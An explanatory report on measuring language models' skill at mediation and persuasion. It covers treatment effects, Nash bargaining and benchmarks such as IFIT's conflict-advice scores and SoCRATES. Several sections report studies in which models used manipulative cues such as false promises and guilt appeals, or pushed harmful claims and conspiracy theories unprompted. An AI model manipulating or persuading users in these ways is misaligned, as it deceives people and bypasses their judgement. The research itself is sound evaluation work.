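# Language Models as Mediators and Persuaders: How the Abilities Are Measured and What Risks They Carry

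## What mediation and persuasion are, and how a change of mind is measured

Mediation is help from a third party who guides people in dispute towards an agreement but cannot impose one. Persuasion is changing someone's belief, attitude or behaviour by communication that the person remains free to reject. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write replies by training on very large amounts of text. They can now attempt both mediation and persuasion, by proposing terms to people who disagree and by arguing users into and out of opinions. Psychologists, political scientists and AI developers have begun to measure how well the models do this, and their results depend heavily on what they count as a settlement or a change of mind.

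### Mediation and its neighbours

The most settled definition of mediation comes from law. The Singapore Convention, a United Nations treaty on enforcing settlements of international commercial disputes, defines it as any process, under whatever name, in which the parties try to settle amicably with the help of a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution" (quoted in NOVA School of Law's commentary on the treaty, *Article 2, No. 3*). This lack of authority separates mediation from arbitration. An arbitrator hears both sides and makes a decision that binds them, whereas mediation produces no settlement unless the parties agree.

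The treaty's definition doesn't mention impartiality. The Singapore Convention on Mediation's *SCM Handbook* includes it as a core value of the practice, along with confidentiality and self-determination. A chatbot that favoured one side would therefore not meet the handbook's definition, but it would still meet the treaty's (if a program can count as a "person") because it would have no power to impose anything.

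In negotiation, the people in dispute deal with each other directly. Mediation is essentially negotiation with the help of a third party. A moderator only keeps a discussion in order, by sharing out turns, enforcing rules and, in an online forum, removing abuse. Moderation can succeed even if the participants disagree as much at the end as they did at the start. A chatbot that moderates a group conversation can become a mediator if it starts to propose terms.

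Much of mediators' work relies on the distinction between positions and interests, which Roger Fisher and William Ury made famous in their 1981 negotiation handbook, *Getting to Yes*. A position is the solution someone demands. Interests are the underlying needs, concerns and hopes, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Focusing On Interests* describes them. The book's best-known example is a quarrel between two men in a library. One wants the window open, the other wants it shut, and they can't agree on how wide a gap to leave. The librarian asks each of them why. The first wants fresh air and the second wants to avoid a draught, so she opens a window in the next room. Leaving the window half open would have been a compromise between their positions, but each man would still have had part of what he objected to. The story comes from Mary Parker Follett, an earlier American writer on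 management. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *To Mary Parker Follett an apology from a fan* (2021) criticises the book for crediting her only in its acknowledgements.

People can disagree about facts or about values, and most real disputes involve some of each. Suppose two neighbours fall out over a proposed cycle lane. Evidence could settle whether the lane would reduce accidents, but not whether fewer accidents are worth slower car journeys. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates the topics of its persuasion test into objective, verifiable claims and subjective opinions. On a factual topic, researchers can check whether people moved towards the truth. A dispute over values has no established answer to check against, so researchers who score compromises need separate criteria for a good one.

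### Persuasion, and where manipulation begins

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as communication that shapes, reinforces or changes beliefs, attitudes or behaviours. This is broader than everyday usage, since someone who already agreed and now agrees more strongly counts as persuaded. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) instead emphasises giving people reasons they can inspect and reject.

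Three other kinds of influence border on persuasion. Coercion controls what people do by force or threats. Deception deliberately causes a false belief. Manipulation, as the word is used from here on, is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Simon treats manipulation as quite different from persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat it as a harmful kind of persuasion, with deception as a special case. A person who moves 10 points because of a good argument gives the same answer on a questionnaire as one who moves 10 points because of a false sense of urgency. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and actions "persuasive efficacy" because it covers both kinds of change.

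Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of the proposed accounts into three families and finds counterexamples to each.

- Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason, for instance because the influence stays hidden. But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, and nagging is a standard example of manipulation.
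- Others hold that it is a form of trickery that leaves the victim with a faulty belief, emotion or reason. Iago's work on Othello fits well. Peer pressure and nagging don't.
- A third group points to pressure that falls short of coercion. That takes in nagging and emotional blackmail but leaves out pure misdirection, where nobody presses anybody. Most of its supporters claim only that some manipulation works this way.

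Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. The working definition above doesn't clearly cover open pressure, which neither deceives people nor obviously bypasses their judgement. In practice, researchers count it as manipulation anyway. The eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues look for in a model's replies include false promises, which are trickery, but also appeals to guilt and pressure to conform, which a listener may notice.

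Selective honesty is even harder to classify. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a speaker who argues for something he sincerely and justifiably believes, but leaves out a true piece of contrary evidence because he fears it would mislead the listener. He says nothing false and gives real reasons, but he also decides for the listener what the listener gets to weigh. Persuasion experiments often come close to this case because researchers usually instruct the model to argue for one side.

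### What the two abilities share

Mediators and persuaders both first have to find out what people want, what they believe, and which of their stated reasons they would give up last. A persuader uses this knowledge to move one person towards a view that somebody chose in advance, while a mediator uses it to look for terms that several people will accept, without knowing at the outset what those terms will be. The two jobs can overlap. Getting the last reluctant party to sign an agreement is persuasion, and a mediator who privately prefers one outcome can use the process to reach it.

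The results of mediation and persuasion have to be measured differently, though. Suppose that one of the two neighbours rates the cycle lane at 20 on a scale of support from 0 to 100, the other rates it at 80, and a mediator brings both to 50. Each has moved 30 points, but their average is still 50, so a persuasion experiment that measures average movement in a chosen direction would show no effect. A dispute can also end without anyone changing their opinion, as the library quarrel did. Studies of mediation therefore have to measure whether the parties accept the terms, and whether any of them was made worse off to secure the others' agreement.

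### How researchers measure a change of mind

Experiments on persuasion measure beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A belief is what a person takes to be true, an attitude is how favourably they regard something, an intention is a plan to act, and behaviour is the act itself. One can change without the others, as the DeepMind study illustrates. Its 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards about a question of public policy, investment or health supplements. They rated their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then take a small step, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and finally could give up or stake part of a cash bonus.

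Akbulut and colleagues found that, on public policy, people who had talked to the model were more willing to sign a petition than people who had read the cards, but the groups' donations did not differ significantly. On investment, the chat affected how many people staked money but had no significant effect on requests for an adviser. On health, the groups held different beliefs, but neither kind of behaviour differed. A reported change in beliefs is therefore weak evidence of how people will act.

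The before-and-after question is the easy part of the design. The harder part is knowing what would have happened without the conversation, and for that researchers use random assignment. Chance alone decides who talks to the model and who goes into a control group. If people chose for themselves, those who opted for the chatbot might be the more curious or the more easily moved, and nobody could separate that from the effect of the chat. Here is a worked example with invented numbers:

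| Average belief, 0 to 100 | Before | Just after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group (talks to the model) | 50 | 58 | 56 |
| Control group (does not) | 50 | 52 | 53 |
| Difference | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The treated group rose by 8 points. The control group rose by 2 without any conversation, perhaps because some people shifted when they thought about the question a second time. The treatment effect is the treated group's average outcome minus the control group's, or 58 − 52 = 6 points. Reporting 8 would overstate the model's effect by including change that would have happened without the conversation.

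What a persuasion experiment measures depends on what its control group does. Schoenegger and colleagues gave their participants a ten-question quiz. A fifth of them worked alone, and either a human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk the rest into particular answers. Comparing the others with the solo group measures the effect of having a persuader at all. In the DeepMind study, the control group read cards that argued for one side, so the comparison measures what a chat adds to one-sided reading, which is a tougher standard. This comparison can understate how persuasive a model is when the cards are themselves persuasive. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, moved people more than the cards on other topics, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect this is part of why the model looked weak on health.

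Is 6 points a lot? Simon offers a homely comparison for an effect of about 10, the average in a British experiment with more than 42,000 participants: someone walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. Statisticians prefer to set the effect against the ordinary spread of opinion, which they measure by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. The result is Cohen's *d*:

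*d* = (treated average − control average) ÷ standard deviation

If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 6 points gives a *d* of 0.3. If people are more divided and the standard deviation is 30, the same effect gives a *d* of 0.2. Researchers use *d* to compare studies that used different scales and to work out how many participants they need. Schoenegger and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,050 participants, 300 of them human persuaders, for a 90% chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.27. A study with a few dozen people in each group will usually miss effects of this size.

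An average also doesn't show how many people moved. An average shift of six points could mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that one person in ten shifted by 60 points and the rest didn't move. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count the people who "flipped", meaning those who started on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal and ended on the model's side. They report the results as odds ratios. If 30 of 100 treated people and 20 of 100 control participants flip, the odds are 30 to 70 and 20 to 80. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, where 1 would mean no effect. Counting flips doesn't measure how far people moved, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but a move from 5 to 45 doesn't.

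Durability is the share of a treatment effect that remains at a later follow-up. In the table, the gap between the groups is 3 points a month later, down from 6, so durability is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. The treated group alone would give a higher figure of 75%, because it keeps 6 points of its original 8-point gain, so the control group has to be measured again too. Some participants also drop out before the follow-up, and if they are the ones who disliked the conversation, the effect will seem to last longer than it did.

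Then there is the problem of politeness. Participants often guess what a study is about, and some of them give the answer that they think the researcher wants. Psychologists call this a demand effect. A control group doesn't automatically remove it. Someone who has just spent ten minutes with a chatbot arguing for a policy can see what the experiment is for, and someone who sat through nothing of the kind cannot. If 2 of the 6 points in the example came from people being obliging, the real change of mind would be 4. (Some people do the reverse and dig in because they feel pushed, which hides part of a real effect.)

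The best defence is to give people a financial reason not to answer out of courtesy. Schoenegger and colleagues offered bonuses to the most accurate quiz takers, so agreeing with a persuader to be polite could lose them money, and warned everyone that their partner's input might not be helpful. Some questions were about events two weeks in the future, which nobody could look up. Akbulut and colleagues used cover stories, telling people in the investment study that they were testing a new financial platform. Their one-sided cards probably help as well, since the control group gets a similar hint about which answer is wanted. Financial incentives don't fully solve the problem, because a person can donate part of a bonus to look generous.

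### Capability and propensity

All the measurements so far concern capability, meaning what a model can do when someone instructs it. Propensity is what it tends to do unasked. A model might be very persuasive on request but never push a view unasked, or it might lecture every user and convince none of them.

Kowal and colleagues built a test that measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. A second language model plays a user who doubts some claim, and a third judges whether the tested model's reply tries to change the user's mind. The researchers score attempts because an argument that fails with one listener may work on another, and because it would be unethical to try to talk real people into terrorism to see whether it works. In 2025 they found that many leading models would often try to persuade users on harmful topics. But they had instructed the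 models to persuade, so the test measures willingness to follow that instruction, which lies somewhere between capability and propensity.

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) removed the instruction to persuade. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, still argued for the claim in 91% of its first replies when the claim was a harmless fact, and in 23% when it was a conspiracy theory. The 91% figure is hardly alarming, since most people would want a model to correct a mistaken user. The 23% figure rose to 59% after the researchers trained the model further on truthful arguments about harmless topics. The study covered only one small model and one training run, and its listeners were simulated, so it doesn't show whether people would have believed the claims.

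The DeepMind study measured both manipulative cues and changes of mind in the same conversations. When the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative cues on questions of public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only a hidden goal, 8.8% did. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they moved on those questions, although the instructed version strengthened more people's existing views in finance and flipped more people's views in health. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to end in less movement towards the model's side. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons they made, and correlations can't establish that the appeals made the model less persuasive. The 8.8% is also an imperfect measure of how often the model uses manipulative cues unasked, because the model still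 had instructions to bring the participant round to one side.

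## Scoring proposed compromises and advice on disputes

The simplest way to test a model's skill at mediation is to give it a written dispute and score its reply. Every model gets the same case, and researchers don't have to recruit people who are in a real dispute. Scorers need a standard for a good reply, and economics has a fairly exact one for proposed compromises.

### What makes a compromise good

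Suppose two business partners, A and B, have to divide a sum of money and the title of director. Each spreads 100 points over the money and the title according to how much they want each one. A puts 70 on the money and 30 on the title, and B does the reverse. If they fail to agree, neither gets anything.

A compromise first has to be acceptable to each side, meaning that each gets more from it than from walking away. A mediator can't impose terms, so a side that would be better off with no deal will reject the proposal. Halving the money and sharing the title passes this test, because it gives each partner 35 + 15 = 50 points.

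They could both do better. If B trades half the money for A's half of the title, A has all the money, B has the whole title, and each has 70 points. Economists call a settlement Pareto efficient (after Vilfredo Pareto) when no available change would make one party better off without making another worse off. The even split isn't Pareto efficient, because the swap helps both partners. The swap works because the partners want different things, as with the open window in the library story.

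Pareto efficiency doesn't guarantee balance. Giving A everything is also Pareto efficient, since any change would cost A something. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the settlement with the highest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal:

Nash product = (A's points with the deal − A's points without it) × (B's points with the deal − B's points without it)

| Settlement | A's points | B's points | Nash product |
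|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Money to A, title to B | 70 | 70 | 4,900 |
| Title to A, money to B | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Everything to A | 100 | 0 | 0 |

One reason to multiply the gains instead of adding them is that a deal giving one side nothing then scores zero, however well the other side does. Another is that the ranking doesn't depend on the size of either side's units. If A had spread 1,000 points instead of 100, every product would be ten times larger and the order would stay the same, whereas in a sum A's wishes would count ten times as much as B's.

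The formula takes the parties' bargaining power as given. If A has another offer worth 60 points, A gains only 10 from the swap, and the highest product (about 933) now comes from giving A the money and a third of the title. A ends up with 80 points and B with about 47, only because A has the other offer. The formula also depends on honest answers. If A has no other offer but pretends to value the money at 40 and the title at 60, the highest product comes from giving A all the money and a sixth of the title. That is worth 75 points by A's true values, while B drops to about 58. The formula also ignores rights, so the result would be the same if B had embezzled the money from A.

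None of the tests below uses this formula, because a dispute described in text has no point values. The testers used checklists or model judges, or asked readers which reply they preferred.

### Advice in violent conflicts

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a non-governmental organisation that works on peace negotiations and political transitions, uses a checklist to score advice on disputes. Its first test, described in *AI on the Frontline* (Bussemaker and Freeman, 2025), used three requests for help written with specialists on each country. In the first, a Jesuit priest in Mexico wants to start a quiet dialogue with a drug cartel. The second comes from a teacher and activist in Darfur who has never been a negotiator and opposes both Sudan's army and its paramilitary rival. The third comes from a Kurdish moderate engaged in dialogue in the Syrian city of Aleppo. Only the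 priest is a third party, so much of the test concerns advice to one side rather than mediation.

On 26 June 2025 the researchers put these requests to the free versions of six chatbots. They kept only the first replies, which averaged 638 words. Five IFIT staff scored each reply without knowing which chatbot had written it, and five others reviewed the mixed or borderline cases. On each of ten criteria, a "strong yes" scored 10 points, a "yes" 5, a "no" 0 and a "strong no" −5, so totals could range from −50 to 100.

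| What the reviewers looked for | Average score, 2025 (maximum 10) |
|---|---|
| Checks the facts of the conflict before advising | 0.2 |
| Checks the user's identity and goals before advising | 0.1 |
| Puts achievable results ahead of ideology | 3.3 |
| Raises alternatives to negotiation | 2.7 |
| Acknowledges trade-offs | 1.3 |
| Discloses risks | 2.2 |
| Recommends taking the other side's perspective | 4.3 |
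| Puts local leadership and knowledge first | 5.7 |
| Recommends supporting measures, such as legal incentives | 5.2 |
| Deals with the order of steps | 1.9 |

The average total was 26.7. The chatbots gave plenty of general advice about peacebuilding but almost never checked anything first. The scoring may partly explain this, because the priest had asked five direct questions and wanted a concise answer, and the test left out follow-up messages, in which a user could add details. But someone about to contact a cartel may well act on the first reply. The marks for risk are also harder to excuse, especially ChatGPT's average of −1.2. Reply length may also have affected the ranking, since the two top scorers, Gemini and Grok, always wrote the longest replies, and the two lowest, DeepSeek and Claude, always wrote the shortest.

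IFIT then tested adding a paragraph before the request to guide the chatbots on all ten points, including asking about the conflict and the user's goals first, disclosing risks and acknowledging trade-offs. IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that scores rose by an average of 17.3 points. ChatGPT rose from 24.8 to 59.7 and DeepSeek from 20.7 to 50.3, both above the pass mark of 50, but the other four chatbots still failed.

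The old and new scores aren't quite comparable. According to IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025), the new scores came from only twelve replies, to the Mexican and Syrian requests, whereas the old scores averaged all three requests. The chatbots had averaged 28.4 on those two requests the first time, so the real gain was probably nearer 16 points than 17.

A more serious problem is that IFIT took the guidance from its own scoring rubric, which was likely to raise scores. Still, the gain shows that the chatbots could do many of these things but hadn't done them unasked, so the low scores in the first round measured propensity more than capability. Even when explicitly told to check the user's goals, the chatbots averaged only 2.8 out of 10 on that point.

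In 2026 IFIT put the three original requests to the same six chatbots again, and IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) gives the new totals:

| Chatbot | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 |

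None of them passed. A year of development raised the average score by about 10 points, less than the gain from one paragraph of guidance in 2025. Scores for individual chatbots are less certain because the test used only three requests, so a couple of unusual replies can move a total by several points. Gemini's fall from first place to fifth may be partly due to chance.

### Working out what the dispute is about

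Before proposing anything, a mediator has to work out how much of a dispute, such as the neighbours' quarrel over the cycle lane, is about facts and how much is about values.

*LLMs as mediators* (Koçak, Puranam and Yegin, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, by repeating an earlier experiment in which people had diagnosed disagreements in short written scenarios. Both models made the distinction about as well as people did. But when they diagnosed an actual conversation in which the dispute was really about values, they consistently found more disagreement about facts, and less about values, than human readers did. GPT-4 did this most when the questions used concrete language specific to the issue. A mediator with this bias would keep offering information to people who already agree on the facts. Both models are now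 old, and the result may not hold for current ones. The IFIT scores still give some reason to keep checking, because a chatbot that asks no questions has little chance of correcting a wrong diagnosis.

### Choosing when to step in

Mediators also have to decide when to speak. Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, studied this with KODIS, a collection of online disputes between pairs of people playing a buyer and a seller. The buyer ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey but received a generic one. The seller denies describing it as a Kobe Bryant jersey and has refused a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They negotiate over the refund, both reviews and whether anyone apologises. Many pairs didn't reach an agreement, even though one could earn them a substantial bonus.

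The researchers showed GPT-4 each dispute one exchange at a time and had it rate, from 1 to 10, how serious the situation was and whether a mediator should step in. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, gives a fuller account of the work and covers 1,782 disputes. GPT-4's ratings averaged 5.51 in disputes that ended without agreement and 3.16 in those that ended with one. The ratings were also higher when participants reported more frustration with each other in questionnaires. GPT-4 did not see the questionnaires, and it did not see the ending in advance.

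This is good evidence that the model can recognise a dispute that is going badly, but weaker evidence that it can predict failure in advance. The averages include the last exchanges, when a buyer and seller who are about to give up may say so openly, and the ratings in failed disputes did rise as the conversation went on.

Models did much worse on a stricter test. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models ten-turn conversations between people from different cultures and asked for the single turn at which a mediator should step in. The right answer was always one of turns three to eight, so a random guess among those six would be right about 17% of the time. The models were right in 11.3% to 35.8% of cases, and asking them to reason step by step made them less accurate. Lee and colleagues traced the errors to a tendency to choose a turn by its position in the conversation,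 regardless of what the speakers had said.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rating how heated a quarrel has become is easier than naming one exact turn, and Lee and colleagues marked an answer wrong even if it was only one turn late. GPT-4o-mini also wrote both sides of their conversations, and the turn counted as correct was the one at which the researchers had told it to start a conflict. After further training on such conversations, three open models found the turn more than 91% of the time, but they may have learned how GPT-4o-mini begins an argument rather than when to intervene. The six models in the original test, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also small or dated by 2026.

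### Writing the message

Several researchers have compared what models write with what people write. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024), one of the earlier comparisons, tested GPT-4o on 50 invented disputes of four messages each, about matters such as undelivered parcels, noise and land. The model and a group of people (the researchers and six law students) each chose one to three of 13 kinds of intervention listed in a Canadian government guide, such as helping the parties understand each other's views, and wrote messages to carry them out. Evaluators compared the results without knowing which were the model's.

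Evaluators judged GPT-4o's choice of the kind of intervention to be as good as the humans' or better in 62% of cases. They preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes and the human choice in 19, and saw no real difference in nine, so the result was close to even. GPT-4o had a clearer advantage in writing the messages. To keep the comparison fair, it based its messages on the interventions that the humans had chosen. Evaluators preferred its version in 60% of cases and rated it at least equal in 84%. They found it smoother and clearer, and noticed that the humans misunderstood the dispute more often.

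None of the writers or evaluators had training in mediation, and none was a native English speaker, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured the model. The human mediators also lost marks for proposing very specific solutions or saying who was at fault, and it is debatable whether they should have. In one dispute, party A asks party B to take a picture of A off social media, and B refuses and makes fun of A. The human mediator told B to delete it because keeping it up without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a different picture that both of them would find funny. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message. It is more diplomatic, and a mediator isn't supposed to act as a judge. But it shares the Nash product's weakness of treating A's legal right as one more preference to work around.

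Hale and colleagues found a similar preference in the jersey disputes. They had 106 people read a dispute up to the point of intervention and compare GPT-4's message with one from an untrained person. Seventy-one thought the model's message was more effective, and 35 thought the human's was. On a ten-point scale for whether the message made a settlement more likely, the model's messages averaged 7.39 and the humans' 6.33. The comparison used only 20 disputes, and both the model and the human had chosen to intervene in all of them, so it can't show whether the model can identify when not to intervene.

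Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, collected 737 Reddit threads containing flame wars, which are long exchanges of personal attacks. Twelve models assessed each quarrel and wrote a message to calm it. A model judge then scored the results from 1 to 10 against principles that other models had drafted for each thread and human annotators had checked. The averages for all twelve models, from a small open one to GPT-5.1, fell between 7.81 and 8.41. Scores this high and this close together are hard to interpret. Bussemaker and Freeman had also tried model judges on their conflict scenarios but stopped using them because the scores were too high even with careful instructions.

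Li and colleagues also compared the models' messages with human-written ones from an earlier collection, using eleven measures of style. The models' messages were longer, denser and much harder to read, with Cohen's *d* of about −2 on a standard readability formula, and they contained fewer hostile words. The humans asked more questions and addressed people directly as "you" more often. Part of the difference may arise because the humans had been replying to other quarrels. The comparison also covers only style, so it doesn't show how someone in the middle of a flame war would react. They might prefer a short question to a balanced essay, or might take "you" as another accusation.

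### Whether the parties would accept it

The people who score these replies would not have to live with the settlement, so they can admire a message that would infuriate both sides. Experts can judge whether advice is careful, and their judgement is probably better than a priest's on whether he should be warned about the dangers of meeting a cartel, but they can't tell whether the cartel would agree to anything. Tan and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to say which of two messages is better without seeing what happens next. Other designs get closer to testing how the parties would respond, by scoring a whole conversation between simulated disputants or by having real groups rank draft statements.

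Hale and colleagues added an untrained human mediator to 98 new disputes over a jersey. When the mediator spoke up, 81% of disputes ended in agreement, compared with 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The mediators rated their own help more highly than the buyers and sellers did. They may have stepped into the harder disputes, which would hide some of their effect. But if untrained mediators do little good, writing better messages than they do is weak evidence that a model can mediate well.

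The researchers then had GPT-4o read the same disputes and mark where it would have intervened. In the half of the disputes where the human mediator's timing was closer to the model's, 11% ended without agreement, compared with 29% in the other half. Disputes also failed less often when the mediator's messages had the same purpose as those GPT-4o would have sent. Hale and colleagues conclude that people who mediate more like the model get better results.

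The result on timing may have another explanation. In a calm dispute, neither the human nor GPT-4o has much reason to say anything, so their timing will match almost perfectly, and calm disputes tend to end in agreement anyway. A long, angry dispute gives them many more chances to differ. The researchers could rule this out by randomly assigning disputes to a model, a human or no mediator. No buyer or seller in the study read a message from GPT-4o, and Hale and colleagues say a model must be tested with real disputants before anyone can judge how well it mediates.

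## Simulated disputes between language models

Recruiting real disputants is slow, and real mediations are usually confidential, so some researchers have language models play the disputants as well as the mediator. Simulated disputants cost little, and they can argue the same dispute twice from the same starting point, once with a mediator and once without, which real people can't do. But this comparison measures skill at mediation only if simulated disputants react to a mediator roughly as people would. There is much less evidence about that than about which model brings simulated disputants closest to agreement.

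### How SoCRATES builds a dispute

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents the most elaborate of these tests. It covers eight areas of conflict: sales and other transactions, healthcare, the environment, deals between businesses, public policy, international relations, law, and disputes within an organisation.

For each area, a model with web access (o4-mini-deep-research) looks for a well-documented public conflict and writes a report on its history, the people involved and what they disagree about. GPT-5.4 then turns the report into a scenario with invented names, two parties and at most four topics, each with a fixed list of options. It has instructions to make at least one topic in every scenario emotionally provocative. One healthcare scenario is based on the planned closure of Mount Sinai Beth Israel, a New York hospital. The owner of "Downtown General Hospital" negotiates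 with a state regulator over emergency care, money for neighbouring hospitals, staff jobs, and who should take responsibility for services the owner cut early. The options on that last topic range from a public apology by the chief executive to a compliance plan with no apology.

Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, plays both parties. Each party has a private goal, a fallback if the talks fail and an opening position on every topic. It also has 100 points, divided among the topics by how much each one matters to it. On each turn, the party writes a short private thought before speaking.

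The researchers first ran every dispute three times without a mediator. A run failed if one party walked away or if 100 turns passed without everyone accepting the same terms. They kept a dispute only if all three runs failed, so that the mediator would not get credit for disputes the parties would have settled anyway. They repeated this until they had 40 disputes, five in each area.

The mediator sees the background, the topics and the conversation so far, but none of the private information. After every turn it can add one message or stay silent. In an example on Yun and colleagues' project website, the ousted co-creator of an app demands shares in a company that offers only cash. The mediator suggests that the real issue is how to recognise the co-creator without putting the company's next round of financing at risk, and asks both sides for their bottom line on a mixed package. The two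 sides agree on guaranteed cash plus later payments that depend on results. As in the library story, there are interests behind two fixed positions, but here the mediator has to guess at them, starting with a list of the topics and options.

Each of the 40 disputes also appears in 14 altered versions. Yun and colleagues changed one of five features at a time:

- **Conflict style.** Both parties compete, avoid the conflict, or put the other side's interests first.
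- **Number of parties.** A third party joins, with its own goals.
- **History.** The background becomes about five times longer.
- **Emotion.** Both parties are calm, both are quick to anger, or there is one of each.
- **Culture.** The parties are American, Chinese or Korean, in six pairings. Each gets a short description based on its country's scores in Geert Hofstede's surveys of national values, but everyone speaks English.

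By changing one feature of a dispute at a time, researchers can see which features cause trouble for a mediator. In real disputes, these features tend to occur together, and the parties are often angry because of a long history.

### The three scores

DeepSeek-V3.2 is also the model judge. For each topic, it finds the turns where the parties discuss the topic or change their position, and rates their agreement at those turns from 1 to 5. Each rating applies until the next one. The researchers rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and average them across topics to get a consensus score for every point in the conversation. They calculate three measures from this score.

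Intervention timeliness measures how soon the mediator speaks after consensus falls by at least 0.1 from one turn to the next:

Timeliness = (1 − turns before the mediator speaks ÷ 10) × 100

An immediate response scores 100, a delay of three turns scores 70, and silence for ten turns scores 0.

Intervention effectiveness measures what happens after each message:

Effectiveness = (consensus five turns later − consensus just before) ÷ (1 − consensus just before) × 100

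Consensus gain compares the end of the dispute with the end of the matching run that had no mediator:

Consensus gain = (final consensus with mediator − final consensus without) ÷ (1 − final consensus without) × 100

Suppose a dispute ends at 0.40 without a mediator and at 0.60 with one. The mediator has closed 0.20 of the 0.60 gap to 1.00, so the gain is 33%. If another dispute goes from 0.70 to 0.90, the rise is the same but the gap was only 0.30, so the gain is 67%. The same rise therefore counts for more when the parties are already close to agreement, and so does a fall. If the second dispute had ended at 0.40 with the mediator, the gain would have been −100%, enough to cancel three results like the first.

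Of the three measures, only consensus gain has a control group, so a rise counted toward effectiveness might have happened without the message.

### What the mediators achieved

Eight models each mediated all 600 versions. The last column of the table covers only the 40 original disputes and gives the median of three runs.

| Mediator | Turns after which it spoke | Timeliness | Effectiveness | Consensus gain, all versions | Consensus gain, original disputes |
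|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.6% | 79.9 | 24.6 | 34.4 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.6% | 80.9 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.1% | 75.8 | 23.1 | 31.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.8% | 76.4 | 24.6 | 30.7 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 16.4% | 79.0 | 18.1 | 21.0 | 44.4 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 14.6% | 72.0 | 19.2 | 20.4 | 35.4 |
| Solar Pro 3 | 32.3% | 84.6 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 24.5 |
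| Qwen3-30B | 31.1% | 84.6 | 19.7 | 15.7 | 40.3 |

The best mediator closed about a third of the gap on average. This does not show the limit of what models could do in 2026, because the eight mediators did not include the largest frontier models. The two closed models among them, from OpenAI and Google, are small, cheap versions. The researchers tried the full GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only as possible disputants, and tested no Claude model. Size seems to help within a family, since Qwen3-235B gained almost twice as much as Qwen3-30B, but it is a poor guide across families, since Nemotron did slightly worse than the much smaller Gemma.

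Solar Pro 3 and Qwen3-30B spoke most often and had the best timeliness scores, but the lowest gains. Their high timeliness scores are partly a product of the formula. By a rough calculation, a model that spoke at random after a third of all turns would score about 80, because it would never be silent for long. These two spoke nearly that often and scored 84.6. A model that spoke at random after one turn in six would score about 58, but DeepSeek-V3.2, which spoke about that often, scored 75.8. DeepSeek's score therefore seems to reflect good timing, while the scores of the two busiest mediators seem to reflect mostly how often they spoke. Speaking less was not enough to produce large gains either, as Nemotron spoke least and still gained little.

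Every mediator did worse over all the versions combined than on the original disputes. Consensus gain fell by between 18.9 and 64.1 points when the parties were competitive. All eight mediators scored lower when both parties were quick to anger, though several kept their scores when both were calm. Cultural identity had the smallest effect, with gains falling somewhat the further the parties were from American norms. Adding a third party lowered the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 much more than those of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B.

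Yun and colleagues also found that messages worked best early, before positions hardened, when the parties were competitive or angry. In disputes with three parties or a long history, messages worked better towards the end, when there was more to summarise.

Parties who put the other side's interests first reduced gains by 13.8 to 66.8 points, about as much as competitive parties did, which is odd because they should be easy to reconcile. Yun and colleagues conclude that one-sided conflicts require an ability that some mediators lack. The scoring may be a simpler explanation. Accommodating parties probably come close to agreement by themselves, so the mediator has little to add and any small setback becomes a large negative percentage.

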